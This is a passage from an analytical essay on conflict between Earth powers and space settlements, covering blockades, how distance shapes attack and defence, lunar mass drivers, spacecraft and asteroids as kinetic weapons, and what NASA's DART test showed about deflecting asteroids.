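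Other estimates vary with the size of the attack. The American Physical Society estimated that worldwide cover would take many hundreds or thousands of interceptors, while Project Ploughshares puts the number at many tens of thousands. Defense One says that stopping any number of missiles from anywhere would take tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites.

A supply ship is a much easier target than a missile. It takes eight or nine minutes to reach orbit, and it leaves from a pad that everyone can watch. An interceptor with six minutes to fly instead of two can cover 2,160 kilometres, so about 35 in orbit would keep one within reach. A ship bound for the Moon or Mars might also spend days or weeks in Earth orbit while tankers refuel it. A fleet of interceptors far too small to protect a country against missiles could still blockade a settlement.

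Nobody has such a fleet yet. The US Space Force has signed 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, with 12 companies to develop prototype orbital interceptors, MeriTalk reported in May 2026. It was unclear then whether the final Golden Dome system would include them. General Michael Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, told lawmakers that the interceptors would not go into production if the military couldn't make them affordable.

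### Is there a strait between Earth and the Moon?

In April 2026, *The Moon Is Turning Into a Strategic Battleground as Nations Eye Trillions* (Rekik, 2026) reported that cislunar space could become a chokepoint for the world economy. The headline credited scientists with the warning, but the article draws on a Space.com article that quoted two policy specialists. Marc Feldman, who directs a centre that studies crime, piracy and governance in space, compared lunar travel to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had just blocked. He argued that lunar travel must also pass through "a few unique and exclusive points of transit". Peter Garretson, a retired US Air Force officer, thought a blockade was certainly possible, but answered only "maybe" when asked whether it could seriously harm the world economy.

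The comparison with Hormuz is weak, because ships can go around a Lagrange point. They can leave Earth in many directions and take three days or several months to reach the Moon. The alternative routes use more propellant or take longer, but a supplier facing a blockade might well accept that. Patrol ships could not easily cover all the routes. A patrol ship that changed its speed by 2 kilometres per second would travel about 170,000 kilometres in a day, less than half the distance to the Moon, and might then have too little propellant to chase anything else.

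The chokepoints are at the two ends of the journey, where ships refuel and where they land. A blockader waiting at the destination doesn't have to guess the route, because supply ships have to slow down and come to a known pad. But the blockader's own ships need supplies from Earth, and they are within reach of settlers who have workshops and propellant on the spot. At the Moon this may be tolerable, since replacements are only days away. At Mars the blockading fleet would have to arrive before the supply ships, and then might have to stay for another two years.

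Turning back a spacecraft is also harder than turning back a ship at sea. A merchant captain can obey a warship and go home, but a spacecraft on its way to Mars probably has too little propellant to return directly to Earth. The blockader would have to let it land, seize it on arrival or destroy it. Suppliers could make that choice harder by putting passengers on board, much as the aircrews of the Berlin airlift made it riskier for the Soviet Union to shoot down Western supply planes. A blockader could destroy uncrewed freighters with much less fear of starting a wider war.

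### What the settlers could do about it

Settlers who expected trouble would start by storing more. At 98 per cent closure, ten years of air, water and food for 1,000 people comes to 365 tonnes. If the settlers make 99 per cent of their own equipment, ten years of the equipment they can't make adds about 150 tonnes. In theory, five or six Starship loads would last them a decade. In practice, the supplies would run out sooner, because some drugs would expire and the settlers would misjudge which parts would fail. The power on Earth could also ration exports from the beginning, so that each ship brought just enough to last until the next and the settlers could not build up a reserve.

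Local industry reduces what the settlers have to store, but a factory needs supplies of its own. Turyshev considers a plant that makes 100 tonnes of products a year and weighs 123 tonnes with its power supply. Over ten years, including three to reach full output, it would cut deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419. Even at full output, it would need 16 tonnes of imported materials and parts a year, and without them production would eventually stop. The most useful factories in an embargo may therefore be repair shops and plants that make simple parts for their own machines, even if importing would be cheaper.

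Garretson (2026) argues in *Resilience from Above* that an enemy would gain less by destroying American satellites and launch sites if factories on the Moon could build replacements, which he calls deterrence by denial. A modest lunar mass driver could launch 4,380 tonnes a year. The same reasoning would apply to settlers, since an embargo on finished goods achieves little against people who can make them. But Garretson wants the United States to own the lunar factories, and if a power on Earth owns the settlers' industry, it can shut down production as well as trade.

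Settlements could also trade with each other. The Moon has metals, Mars has carbon and nitrogen, and some asteroids have plenty of water. Turyshev notes that a network of settlements could be self-sufficient even if none of its members were. However, young settlements would tend to lack the same things, such as a chip industry and a full range of drugs. Trade could also be slow, because launch windows between Mars and Ceres come about every 38 months, a year further apart than those between Mars and Earth.

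A second supplier on Earth would be the most effective answer. At 98 per cent closure, with 99 per cent of equipment made locally, 1,000 people on Mars would need about 110 tonnes of imports per launch window, little more than one Starship load. A rival could sustain them by sending one or two ships every 26 months, so a blockade would have to stop nearly every ship. But a power that dominated Earth might persuade or threaten its rivals into not launching. The settlers would also have to accept the rival's terms, which might include the same obedience they had refused the first power.

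## How distance changes the balance between attack and defence

The 26 months between launch windows to Mars would hamper attackers, blockaders and suppliers alike. But distance in space involves signal delay, journey time and the wait for a launch window, and these don't always increase together.

| | Moon | Mars | Ceres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light delay, one way | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes | 13 to 33 minutes |
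| Journey using the least propellant | 5 days, or 3 with slightly more | 259 days | 1.3 years |
| Interval between launch windows | Almost none | 780 days | 467 days |

Ceres is much further away than Mars, but its launch windows come more often because it orbits the Sun more slowly, so Earth laps it sooner.

### How force weakens on the way

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1962 that a country is strongest at home and weaker the further away it sends its forces. He called this the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes his diagram, which places two countries at points on a line. Each country's strength slopes down from its home towards the other's. They are equally strong where the slopes cross, and each has the advantage on its own side of that point. But a very strong country may still be stronger than its opponent at the opponent's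 home, and then the slopes never cross. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that research on why states fight suffers because scholars have forgotten the gradient.

In space, the gradient can be expressed as tonnes delivered per tonne launched. The table shows how much of every 100 tonnes leaving low Earth orbit would reach each destination. The figures are for an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres per second and include the empty tanks and engines.

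| Destination | Hitting without braking | Landing gently |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 41 tonnes | 19 tonnes |
| Mars | 36 tonnes | 28 tonnes |
| Ceres | 25 tonnes | 6 tonnes |

Most of the mass is lost before any of these journeys begins, because fewer than seven of every 100 tonnes on the launch pad reach low Earth orbit. After that, distance has little effect on how much mass a projectile can deliver. Mars at its closest is about 140 times as far away as the Moon, but only about an eighth less mass arrives there. A gentle landing takes less propellant on Mars than on the Moon, because the Martian atmosphere slows the spacecraft.

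The gradient is much steeper when measured in ships. Between one Mars launch window and the next, a reusable ship could make 78 ten-day round trips to the Moon but only one trip to Mars. A power would therefore need dozens of times as many ships to keep reinforcing an army on Mars as on the Moon. Projectiles avoid this problem because they don't have to return for reuse.

Boulding recognised that an attacker loses less strength over distance if it has bases near the target. If a power on Earth put weapons in Mars orbit or a garrison in a Martian settlement before any quarrel began, its forces would already be in place when fighting started. To prevent this, the settlers would have to object in peacetime, when they might still depend on that power for spare parts.

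### What a faster attack costs

An attacker can shorten the journey by using more propellant. These figures for Mars are approximate and assume that both planets have circular orbits in the same plane.

| Time to Mars | Delta-v from low Earth orbit (km/s) | Mass ratio | Speed at impact (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 days | 3.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 130 days | 4.2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 90 days | 5.7 | 5.1 | 14 |
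| 45 days | 13 | about 40 | 23 |

Halving the journey time requires only about a fifth more starting mass, but cutting it to 45 days requires about 14 times as much. As at the Moon, a faster projectile also hits harder. On the 90-day route it hits with six times as much energy per kilogram as on the slowest route, while the starting mass less than doubles. An attacker who only wanted to destroy the town would probably choose a faster route even if the settlers couldn't see the projectile.

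A ship carrying soldiers has to lose that speed again. Using rockets to remove the additional 8 kilometres per second or so would multiply the ship's mass by about ten. Mars's air could provide some of the braking, but the heating rises steeply with speed. A quick attack is therefore much more practical for destroying a settlement than for capturing it.

More efficient engines would help only an attacker who planned well ahead. *Projecting Space Battle Physics* (Shoer, 2010) explains that engineers usually have to choose between powerful engines and efficient ones. An ion engine can use electricity to expel charged particles at 30 kilometres per second, so a delta-v of 13 kilometres per second needs a mass ratio of only about 1.5. But its thrust is so small that NASA's Dawn probe had to run its ion engines for almost six years in total to change its speed by about 11.5 kilometres per second.

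### Seeing an attack coming

Rockets are easy to see while their engines are firing. Infrared sensors in orbit can detect a missile launch within seconds, according to Via Satellite (2026). In the essay *Colder Wars*, Branwen (2009) reports that telescopes could spot the Space Shuttle's small manoeuvres from the asteroid belt and its launch from beyond Pluto. A rough calculation suggests that this is plausible for a big rocket. Starship's upper stage puts about 25 gigawatts into its exhaust. If 1 per cent of that came out as visible light, a good survey telescope could detect it from further away than Saturn. From Mars, however, the exhaust would appear very close to Earth, whose far brighter light could hide it. The settlers would do better with their own sensors near Earth, or a friendly state that told them about launches.

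Once the engines stop, the craft coasts and cools. A black object a metre wide reflects so little sunlight that the same telescope would probably miss it until it was a few hundred thousand kilometres from Mars. That leaves about a day's warning on the slowest route and perhaps five hours on the 90-day one. If the settlers saw the launch, they would have months of warning and know roughly where to look, and a coasting object is much easier to follow than to discover.

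Writers disagree about whether surprise is possible in space, partly because they imagine different attackers. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, calls space combat "stealth-dependent" and imagines warships attacking with drones to avoid revealing their own position. Branwen thinks a fleet of powered ships could not hide, but an asteroid coasting towards its target could, especially if the attacker blackened it with soot. The victims might not know whom to blame. Branwen is writing about war between star systems, though, and a power on Earth could attack a town with something much smaller than an asteroid. Settlers might still not know whom to blame if several countries had suitable rockets and the settlers missed the launch.

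A more practical way to achieve surprise is to disguise the weapon. *Offensive Dominance in Space*, a 2024 article by Goodman, a US Space Force major, points out that tracking a satellite doesn't reveal what it carries. A suspected Russian nuclear satellite alarmed the United States even though the US could follow its orbit. Against a settlement, the obvious disguise is a supply ship. Settlers who import their food have to let ships approach at every launch window and then open the cargo. A self-sufficient town could make every visitor stop far away for inspection, or refuse visitors.

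Goodman, following Clausewitz, argues that surprise matters more in individual battles than in a whole war. But a settlement with only one habitat might lose the war in the first battle, so surprise could still decide the outcome.

### Attack and defence in Earth orbit

Most of the published argument about whether attack or defence has the advantage in space concerns satellites. Goodman gives three reasons for calling space "offence dominant", but uses the term loosely to mean that attack is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defence. The first reason is cost. The 24 satellites needed for GPS, the American navigation system, would cost about $11.9 billion at current prices, while researchers jammed a drone's GPS at close range with a $420 radio. Jamming at useful military distances would also need an amplifier, which typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. The second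 is that cheaper launches and refuelling in orbit make it easier to move weapons into position. The third is that better tracking leaves satellites with fewer places to hide.

Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (*Space and Defense*, 2025) argues that space deprives defenders of the nearby supplies, hiding places and fortified positions that help them on Earth. It also argues that space weakens the forces that usually halt an advance on Earth. Kleitz therefore thinks the best defence is an immediate counterattack.

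In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend (2020) calls the belief that attack dominates a "misperception". Townsend, a US Army officer, agrees that a single satellite is nearly impossible to defend, because "the bullet is always cheaper than the target". But a country needs the information that satellites gather and carry, which it can get from other satellites. Townsend thinks the balance strongly favours attack against one satellite, is about even against a constellation, and slightly favours defence if the attacker aims to deny a country all use of space. An attacker also risks hitting a commercial satellite that serves a neutral country.

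Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the clearest example of the value of large constellations. Van Son's *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* puts the cost of each satellite in orbit at about $1.84 million and the cost of an American missile that could destroy one at $9.5 million. The constellation then had 3,271 satellites and has grown a great deal since, so losing one would hardly matter. Van Son's missile example comes from a 2008 American operation that Goodman uses to support the opposite conclusion. Goodman puts the cost of the whole operation at $40 million to $60 million, but the satellite it destroyed was worth hundreds of millions. That attack cost far less than its target, whereas the missile needed to destroy a Starlink satellite would cost about five times as much as the satellite.

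The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* follows Clausewitz in treating defence as the stronger form of war, but only for defenders who have prepared. It says the United States had not prepared its satellites well enough to gain this advantage.

A town on the ground has the advantages that Kleitz thinks space removes. It can shelter under soil, hide its stores in tunnels and repair damage in its own workshops. But the town is even harder to replace than an expensive satellite. Goodman gives a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram to low orbit. At that price, landing the 30,000 tonnes of equipment that Turyshev allows for 1,000 people on Mars would cost about $160 billion. Sending a four-tonne projectile to hit the town would cost about $17 million. If one hit could destroy the town, the attacker would spend less than 1/9,000 of what it cost to deliver the equipment.

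Townsend's definition compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending, which gives a very different answer. Delivering a ten-tonne excavator to Mars would cost about $54 million. If it could bury five small habitats under 20 metres of soil before it wore out, that would be about $11 million per habitat. This is a little less than the cost of sending the projectile, so neither side would have a large advantage. These figures leave out the cost of building the weapon and the excavator, and an attacker could aim at the town's antennas or radiators instead of the buried habitats.

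### Millidge's war between galaxies

The AI researcher Millidge (2025) argues that defence has the advantage at very great distances. Millidge imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, each controlling a galaxy, 2.5 million light years apart. Their main weapons are lasers, projectiles travelling near the speed of light, and invasion ships.

A laser beam gives no warning, but across 2.5 million light years the attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit after that long, but habitats that change their orbits at random don't. Lasers could devastate a civilisation that built everything around its stars, but would mostly miss one that kept moving.

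A projectile can look for targets as it approaches, but even at nine-tenths of the speed of light, it arrives about a quarter of a million years after the light from its launch. Defenders who spot it can blind its sensors, disable its engines and push it slightly off course instead of destroying it. It will then almost certainly hit nothing, because space is so empty.

Invasion ships must carry the propellant to slow down all the way, then point their exhaust towards the defenders for what may be thousands of years. If they survive, they face an enemy whose factories and supplies are nearby. Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender could use far fewer resources than the attacker. An unprepared one might lose almost everything in the first strike. Over shorter distances, attack and defence would be "much more finely balanced".

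*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, raises nine objections but concludes that the essay is probably right. One objection is that Millidge greatly underestimates how much a laser beam spreads. Millidge suggests mirrors thousands of kilometres wide. The usual formula gives a width of about 100 million kilometres for a spot 300 kilometres in radius, and the review's own estimate is much larger. Greater spreading would make attack harder, which supports Millidge's conclusion.

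The review also argues that deflecting a projectile takes much more than a small push, and estimates that it would take about 10²⁰ joules for one weighing a million tonnes. But accelerating that projectile to nine-tenths of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, so even by this estimate the defender would need only a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

Two of the other objections matter more for settlements. First, attackers don't need recent sightings of a target if they can predict where it will be, so fixed installations are easy to hit. Second, Millidge's conclusion that neither side can conquer the other depends heavily on the assumption that the two are equal.

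### The same argument for a town on Mars

Some steps in Millidge's argument still hold for an attack on a fixed town across interplanetary distance, but those that rely on the target being able to move do not.

| Step in the argument | Does it hold for a town on Mars? |
|---|---|
| Attackers have to aim at old positions | No, because the town doesn't move |
| Defenders have time to react | Yes, if they see the launch; otherwise they may have a day or less |
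| A small push makes a projectile miss | Only if the projectile can't steer back |
| Invaders have to brake in full view | Yes, though Mars's air shortens the braking |
| Defenders have factories close at hand | Only if they have already built them |
| Defenders can scatter and keep moving | They can scatter, but buried habitats can't move |

A push that changed a four-tonne projectile's sideways speed by 12 centimetres per second a day before impact would make it miss by 10 kilometres. A guided projectile could cancel that push with about 130 grams of propellant, so the settlers would have to disable its steering or break it up early. Millidge's defenders also have to disable the steering, but they may have centuries to do it.

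An attacker that knew a settlement's fixed position would still need spacecraft near Mars or informants in the town to find out which habitats were occupied. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, the Hubble Space Telescope can't distinguish surface details much smaller than 13 kilometres. The attacker would need the spacecraft or informants again after the attack to learn whether anyone had survived. The settlers could blind or destroy the spacecraft, but informants might be harder to stop.

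Free-flying habitats come closer to Millidge's mobile civilisation, although their size limits how well they can dodge. At Mars's greatest distance from Earth, a laser near Earth would aim at where its target was 22 minutes earlier, and the beam would take another 22 minutes to arrive. A ship that began accelerating at one millimetre per second squared as that light left it would be about 3.6 kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived. A million-tonne habitat would need roughly 750 tonnes of propellant to do the same.

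The assumption of equal sides is the hardest to defend. The American strategist Wohlstetter criticised a similar mistake about nuclear forces in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968). Some theorists thought small forces were safe because an attacker would use up several missiles for each one it destroyed. Wohlstetter replied that such ratios show what each side has to spend, "but not whether they can easily afford it". In one of his examples, about 20 advanced Soviet missiles with ten warheads each, only about 2 per cent of the Soviet strategic force, had a 90 per cent chance of destroying France's bombers and planned land-based missiles.

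Distance makes an attack on a lunar or Martian city less efficient, but a small city would need a far greater advantage than distance provides. A tonne of defensive equipment made on Mars is already where the settlers need it, while a one-tonne projectile from Earth requires about 40 tonnes on the launch pad. Suppose this gave the settlers a 40 to 1 advantage in cost, which is generous because most of those 40 tonnes are cheap propellant. If a city of 50,000 had the same average income as Earth and spent a tenth of it on defence, a power on Earth could outspend it 40 to 1 for about $3 billion a year, or around 0.0025 per cent of world output.

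### How distance delays help, negotiation and revenge

Distance also slows anyone who wants to help the settlers. If an attack leaves for Mars during a launch window and takes the route that needs the least fuel, it arrives 259 days later. A friendly state that waited to see what happened would then have to wait another 521 days for the next window. Its ships would take 259 days to get there, so help would arrive 780 days after the attackers did. Both help and further attacks could reach the Moon within a week.

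The attacker's reinforcements for Mars would face the same 780-day delay. Settlers with working factories could use the time to repair habitats, dig deeper and build interceptors. But if the attack had damaged their only oxygen plant, they would die long before either fleet arrived. Their best source of help would be other towns on Mars, which wouldn't have to wait for a launch window, although the attacker might have hit those towns too.

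Negotiators on Earth could get an answer from the Moon in under three seconds, from Mars in 6 to 45 minutes, and from Ceres in 26 to 66 minutes. For about two weeks every 26 months, the Sun also disrupts radio signals between Earth and Mars unless a relay spacecraft can send them around it. These delays matter when forces are close together, though they might not matter much during months of talks, since diplomats managed for centuries with letters. The commander of a blockading ship at Mars may have to decide whether to fire on an approaching freighter before any advice can arrive from Earth, and an autonomous weapon might make that decision without a person.

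A long flight could also help an attacker bargain. A nuclear missile on Earth reaches its target in about half an hour, which leaves almost no time to negotiate after launch. An attacker could launch a guided projectile at a settlement, give the settlers months to comply, and promise to steer it away if they did. This would be more believable than a threat to launch later. But the settlers could use those months to move people out of the target area and ask other countries for help. They would also have to trust the promise and the steering system, because a radio failure might kill them even after they had given in.

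Retaliation would be slow as well. If settlers on Mars survived an attack and struck back by the route that needs the least fuel, they would have to wait about 450 days for a launch window to Earth, and the journey would take another 259. The punishment would arrive nearly two years after the attack, and almost three years after the attacker's launch. The leader who ordered the attack might have left office by then, and might care less about a punishment that fell on a successor. But the attacking country's government would not know during those two years whether a counterattack was coming.

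## What settlers could threaten in return

A counterattack from Mars might take two years to arrive, but one from the Moon could reach Earth in about five days. The settlers would probably start with equipment built for peaceful work, such as electromagnetic launchers, cargo ships and machinery for mining asteroids. They could also attack satellites or stop trading with Earth.

### Lunar mass drivers

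In the 1970s, the American physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed lunar mass drivers to move freight. According to David, a columnist for Space.com, O'Neill wanted them to throw baseball-sized chunks of ore off the Moon. Workers in space would turn the ore into colonies and into satellites that collect solar power for Earth. O'Neill built the first prototype at MIT with Henry Kolm and student volunteers. Later prototypes suggested that a track only 160 metres long could launch material off the Moon.

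Reaching lunar escape speed in 160 metres takes an acceleration of about 1,800 times Earth's gravity. Ore can withstand that, but delicate cargo needs gentler acceleration and therefore a longer track. At 100 times Earth's gravity, the track would be nearly 3 kilometres long.

PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976) gives a planned throughput of up to a million tons a year. NASA's 1975 summer study, in a chapter republished by the National Space Society, calculated that launching a million tonnes a year at lunar escape speed takes an average of 89 megawatts, the output of a small power station. *Space Settlements*, the study's published report, allows 4,000 tonnes for the launcher and 9,900 tonnes for its nuclear power plant. All of this would be sent from Earth, which would take about 140 Starship loads.

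One tonne of rock reaching Earth at 11 kilometres per second carries as much energy as about 14 tonnes of TNT. Launching it from the Moon takes about 0.9 megawatt-hours, roughly the electricity an American household uses in a month, and Earth's gravity supplies nearly all the rest. If settlers aimed the whole million tonnes a year at Earth, the rock would deliver energy equal to about 40 kilotons of TNT a day.

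The air would stop almost all of that energy before it reached the ground. Preston and colleagues note that stony objects around 10 metres across enter the atmosphere almost every year but break up too high to be useful as weapons. O'Neill's mass driver, used as he designed it, would therefore produce only a meteor shower. To hurt people on the ground, the settlers would need re-entry vehicles or nuclear warheads.

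The American Foreign Policy Council's *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers* (2026) urges the United States to invest early in lunar mass drivers, which it expects to deliver thousands of tons of material to low Earth orbit or elsewhere. According to *Lunar mass drivers*, a news summary, council analyst Andre Sonntag warns that in a war a mass driver could become a nearly undetectable first-strike weapon, able to launch kinetic projectiles, anti-satellite weapons or nuclear warheads. Current prototypes can launch only small payloads.

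"Nearly undetectable" is partly right. A mass driver has no rocket exhaust, so the infrared satellites that watch for missile launches would not detect it firing. But everyone would know where the track was, and a power on Earth could watch it from a satellite or a camera on the ground nearby. After launch, the projectiles would take days to arrive.

Sonntag's description of the mass driver as a first-strike weapon is more telling, because it would make a poor second-strike force. It is fixed in place on the surface, its coils must stay precisely aligned, and it can't fire without its power plant. A solid four-tonne projectile from Earth would leave a crater about 50 metres wide, enough to destroy nearly a third of a 160-metre track. Sending one would cost about $15 million at the launch price of $1,500 per kilogram used earlier, while landing the launcher and power plant from the NASA study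 would cost around $110 billion.

The settlers could keep firing until the projectile arrived, three to five days after they saw it leave Earth. In that time, a mass driver of O'Neill's size could throw another 8,000 to 14,000 tonnes. If the attacker already had weapons in lunar orbit, the settlers would have an hour or two at most. Settlers who could make coils and power equipment themselves might repair the damage or build several tracks, as Heinlein's rebels did. A town that imported those parts would probably lose its launcher on the first day of the war.

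### Ships as weapons

Any fast spacecraft carries a great deal of energy, so it can do damage by hitting something. Branwen also quotes a rule from the science fiction writer Larry Niven that an engine that works by throwing out exhaust is as good a weapon as it is an engine. In Niven's story, the exhaust does the damage.

In *The lethality of interplanetary warfare*, Crawford and Baxter (2015) argue that interplanetary societies would handle such huge energies that any war between them would be catastrophically lethal. In their view, settlers could not fight a war of liberation like the American Revolution without threatening humanity's survival. They conclude that people must set up a political framework that guarantees the colonies' liberty without war.

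Consider a ship of 1,000 tonnes arriving at 30 kilometres per second. Its energy is

½ × 1,000,000 kg × (30,000 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules

or about 108 kilotons of TNT. That is roughly eight times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but only about a quarter of the energy of the Chelyabinsk meteor, which killed nobody. A ship is mostly thin walls and empty space, so it would probably break up even higher than the meteor did. If its crew gave it a heat shield strong enough to survive, the shield would also slow it down, as it does for any returning capsule.

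A ship that took the lowest-energy route from Mars would reach Earth at about 11.6 kilometres per second and hit with the energy of 16 kilotons of TNT. To arrive at 30 kilometres per second instead, a chemical rocket would have to gain another 18, and so start with about 150 times as much mass. Only a society with much better engines could threaten Earth in this way.

According to Nautilus, Crawford and Baxter also consider Earth's strong gravity a disadvantage for Earth, but at 30 kilometres per second gravity accounts for only about 14 per cent of the ship's energy.

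The danger such ships pose to the species can be judged against that of nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge quotes a figure of 13,000 megatons for all nuclear weapons since 1945 combined. Matching that would take about 120,000 ships of 1,000 tonnes, more than any early settlement could have, and most of their energy would go into the upper air.

Higher speeds make Crawford and Baxter's claim much more plausible. If the same ship travelled 1,000 times faster, at a tenth of the speed of light, it would carry a million times the energy, or 108,000 megatons. Planetary scientists expect impacts to start to harm the whole world at around that energy. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, argues that any spacecraft able to reach another star in a reasonable time is a weapon of mass destruction. In one of its examples, the victims get 12 to 24 hours' warning of an impact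 of 145,000 megatons. But a society that could build such a ship would be far beyond any stage of settlement considered here.

The other way to reach such energies is to use a much larger mass. Crawford returned to the subject in *Brightening the Skies* (2022), where he emphasised the danger of asteroids, which could cause a catastrophe on the scale of an extinction. He proposes that settlements belong to a federal government from their foundation. Distance would not prevent this, he argues, because a radio message reaches Mars in far less time than the weeks a letter might have taken from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787. But if settlers had left Earth to escape a dominant power, the same power might dominate the federation.

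### How asteroids became a threat

In their 1964 book *Islands in Space*, Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed a "planetoid bomb" as a deterrent. Deudney quotes the proposal in Open Forum's *Planet wars*. They imagined capturing an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres across, which would hit with the energy of several million megatons and leave a crater 30 to 80 kilometres wide. They expected it to destroy whole countries, but thought this would be less bad than a nuclear war because it would produce no fallout.

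Cole and Cox called it the ideal deterrent. Bringing it down would take at least several hours, so an enemy would not fear a surprise attack, and nobody could stop it even with several days' notice. They added that the attacker might escape retaliation, because the impact would look like a natural disaster. This contradicts the rest of their case, since a deterrent works only if the enemy knows who would be responsible.

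In the 1990s, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in articles and in his book *Pale Blue Dot* that deliberate misuse of asteroid deflection technology could become a greater danger than natural impacts, because impacts large enough to threaten civilisation are so rare. Writers now call this the deflection dilemma.

Deudney accepts that people must eventually be able to deflect asteroids. In *Planet wars*, published shortly before NASA tested the technique in 2022, he proposes that only a consortium of leading states should do it, with staff from their armed forces. He would ban any single government or private company from changing an asteroid's orbit. Under this rule, settlers in the asteroid belt could not legally move nearby asteroids.

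According to Founders Pledge, Deudney thinks the danger would grow after people settled space. Anyone who dropped a large asteroid on Earth today would suffer from its effects on the climate, but people on Mars would not. Settlers might also routinely move asteroids for their minerals, and might come to see everyone on Earth as a single enemy.

Founders Pledge doubts that last step. Earth would probably still have many rival countries, and settlers might be hostile to some and friendly with others. If one of those countries was secretly sending them spare parts, an impact that changed the world's climate would hurt that supplier as well as their enemy.

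### What an asteroid could do, and how soon

The energies in this table assume ordinary stone arriving at 20 kilometres per second. The lunar rock and the ship are included for comparison.

| What arrives | Energy | Time on the way |
|---|---|---|
| One tonne of lunar rock | 14 tonnes of TNT | About 5 days |
| 1,000-tonne ship at 30 km/s | 108 kilotons | Weeks to months |
| Asteroid 100 metres across | About 65 megatons | Months to years |
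| Asteroid 300 metres across | About 1,800 megatons | Years |
| Asteroid 1 kilometre across | About 65,000 megatons | Years to decades |

Some published figures are far higher. Founders Pledge reproduces a figure from Deudney's *Dark Skies* of 4 million megatons for asteroids 100 to 300 metres across. A single asteroid of that size could not carry that much energy at any speed usual in the solar system, so the figure may cover all such asteroids together. Preston and colleagues at RAND estimate about 100 megatons for an object slightly more than 100 metres across, which fits the calculation here.

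In an appendix on asteroids as weapons, the RAND report finds that the basic technology is understood, but that an attack would take months at best once the decision was made. During those months, the opponent could force the attacker to give up the weapon, or the attacker's own government might change its mind. The appendix allows that a society with a long memory for grudges might find a few months trivial, but it would still have to convince its enemies of that in advance.

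Cost is the other obstacle. The United States spent about $20 billion, in 1996 dollars, on the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs. The RAND team thought the infrastructure for asteroid weapons would cost at least ten times as much, and noted that chemical and biological weapons would be even cheaper than nuclear ones. They expected asteroid weapons to remain "safely in the realm of science fiction".

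That comparison assumes a country on Earth that would have to build a space industry for the purpose. A mature society in the asteroid belt would already own much of the equipment, so the extra cost could be modest. But the delay would remain, and a power on Earth that noticed the asteroid coming could destroy the settlement months before impact.

### Hitting Earth and missing it

Al Globus, who answered Deudney in The Space Review, argues that aiming an asteroid at Earth is far harder than deflecting one. To save Earth, people need only make the asteroid arrive a few minutes early or late, because Earth moves by its own width in about seven minutes. An attacker has to predict the whole path accurately, accounting for the initial push and the slight pressure of sunlight over the following years. Founders Pledge makes the same point with a picture of a target, where Earth is a small circle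 and everything outside it is a miss. Defenders can therefore stop an attack with cruder technology than the attacker needs.

Globus adds that any sensible programme to protect Earth would track large asteroids and detect any tampering. Because a spy in the tracking organisation could hide the change, he suggests having several independent organisations. He also points out that a particular asteroid may not pass near a chosen target for centuries.

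Founders Pledge also lists an asteroid's drawbacks as a weapon: it is indiscriminate, hard to conceal, usable only once and slow. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, about the speed of the fastest known asteroids, it would take over 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Negotiations could end the quarrel before the asteroid arrived.

Asteroids are harder to spot than this argument assumes. Preston and colleagues at RAND mention one over 100 metres across that astronomers found only four days before its closest approach in 1996. Surveys have improved a great deal since, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 asteroids over 140 metres across that come near Earth. Defenders who found an asteroid late would have to divert it in the last part of its path, where Preston and colleagues warn that even an advanced nation would have less chance of success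 with a larger object.

Globus also concedes that an industry that regularly moved asteroids would eventually learn to aim them. But he thinks mining may never require moving them, because companies would probably take the factory to the asteroid and ship only refined products. If he is right, even a prosperous mining society might have little practice at moving whole asteroids.

### What DART measured

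The only full-scale evidence of how well people can predict an asteroid's deflection comes from NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). On 26 September 2022, a spacecraft of about 580 kilograms hit Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres across, at 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the deflection by timing its orbit. Neither asteroid was a danger to Earth.

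Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. The impact shortened that by about 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Much of the push came from rock that flew off the surface and drove the asteroid the other way, like exhaust from a rocket. Mission scientists estimated that Dimorphos received about 3.6 times the spacecraft's momentum, with a plausible range of 2.2 to 4.9 depending on the asteroid's density, which they did not know.

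A team led from the University of Maryland traced 104 boulders in pictures taken by DART's small companion spacecraft. In 2025 the team reported that the boulders carried about three times as much momentum as DART had, much of it at right angles to DART's path. This sideways push may have tilted Dimorphos's orbit by up to a degree. The European probe Hera, launched in 2024 to study Dimorphos and measure its mass, was due to arrive in late 2026.

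An error of this kind matters little to people protecting Earth with years to spare, because twice the expected push makes the asteroid miss by more. For an attacker, the same error would send the asteroid past Earth or into the wrong country. DART therefore supports Globus and Founders Pledge on the difficulty of aiming. Deudney had written that success would demonstrate a destructive capability far greater than that of nuclear weapons. DART showed that people can change an asteroid's motion, but the change was less than 3 millimetres per second, and after so small a push an asteroid that size would need decades to drift by the width of Earth.

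Repeated tests would improve the predictions, but other countries would see the tests. If settlers practised on asteroids to gain a deterrent, a power on Earth would have a strong reason to attack before they finished.

### Satellites and debris

Settlers could damage satellites much more easily than cities, because no air protects a satellite. Half a kilogram of rock at 11 kilometres per second, harmless to people on the ground, carries the energy of about 7 kilograms of TNT. Far smaller particles also do damage. Wiegert (2025), who studied what debris from an asteroid impact on the Moon might do to satellites, treats anything larger than a tenth of a millimetre as a hazard.

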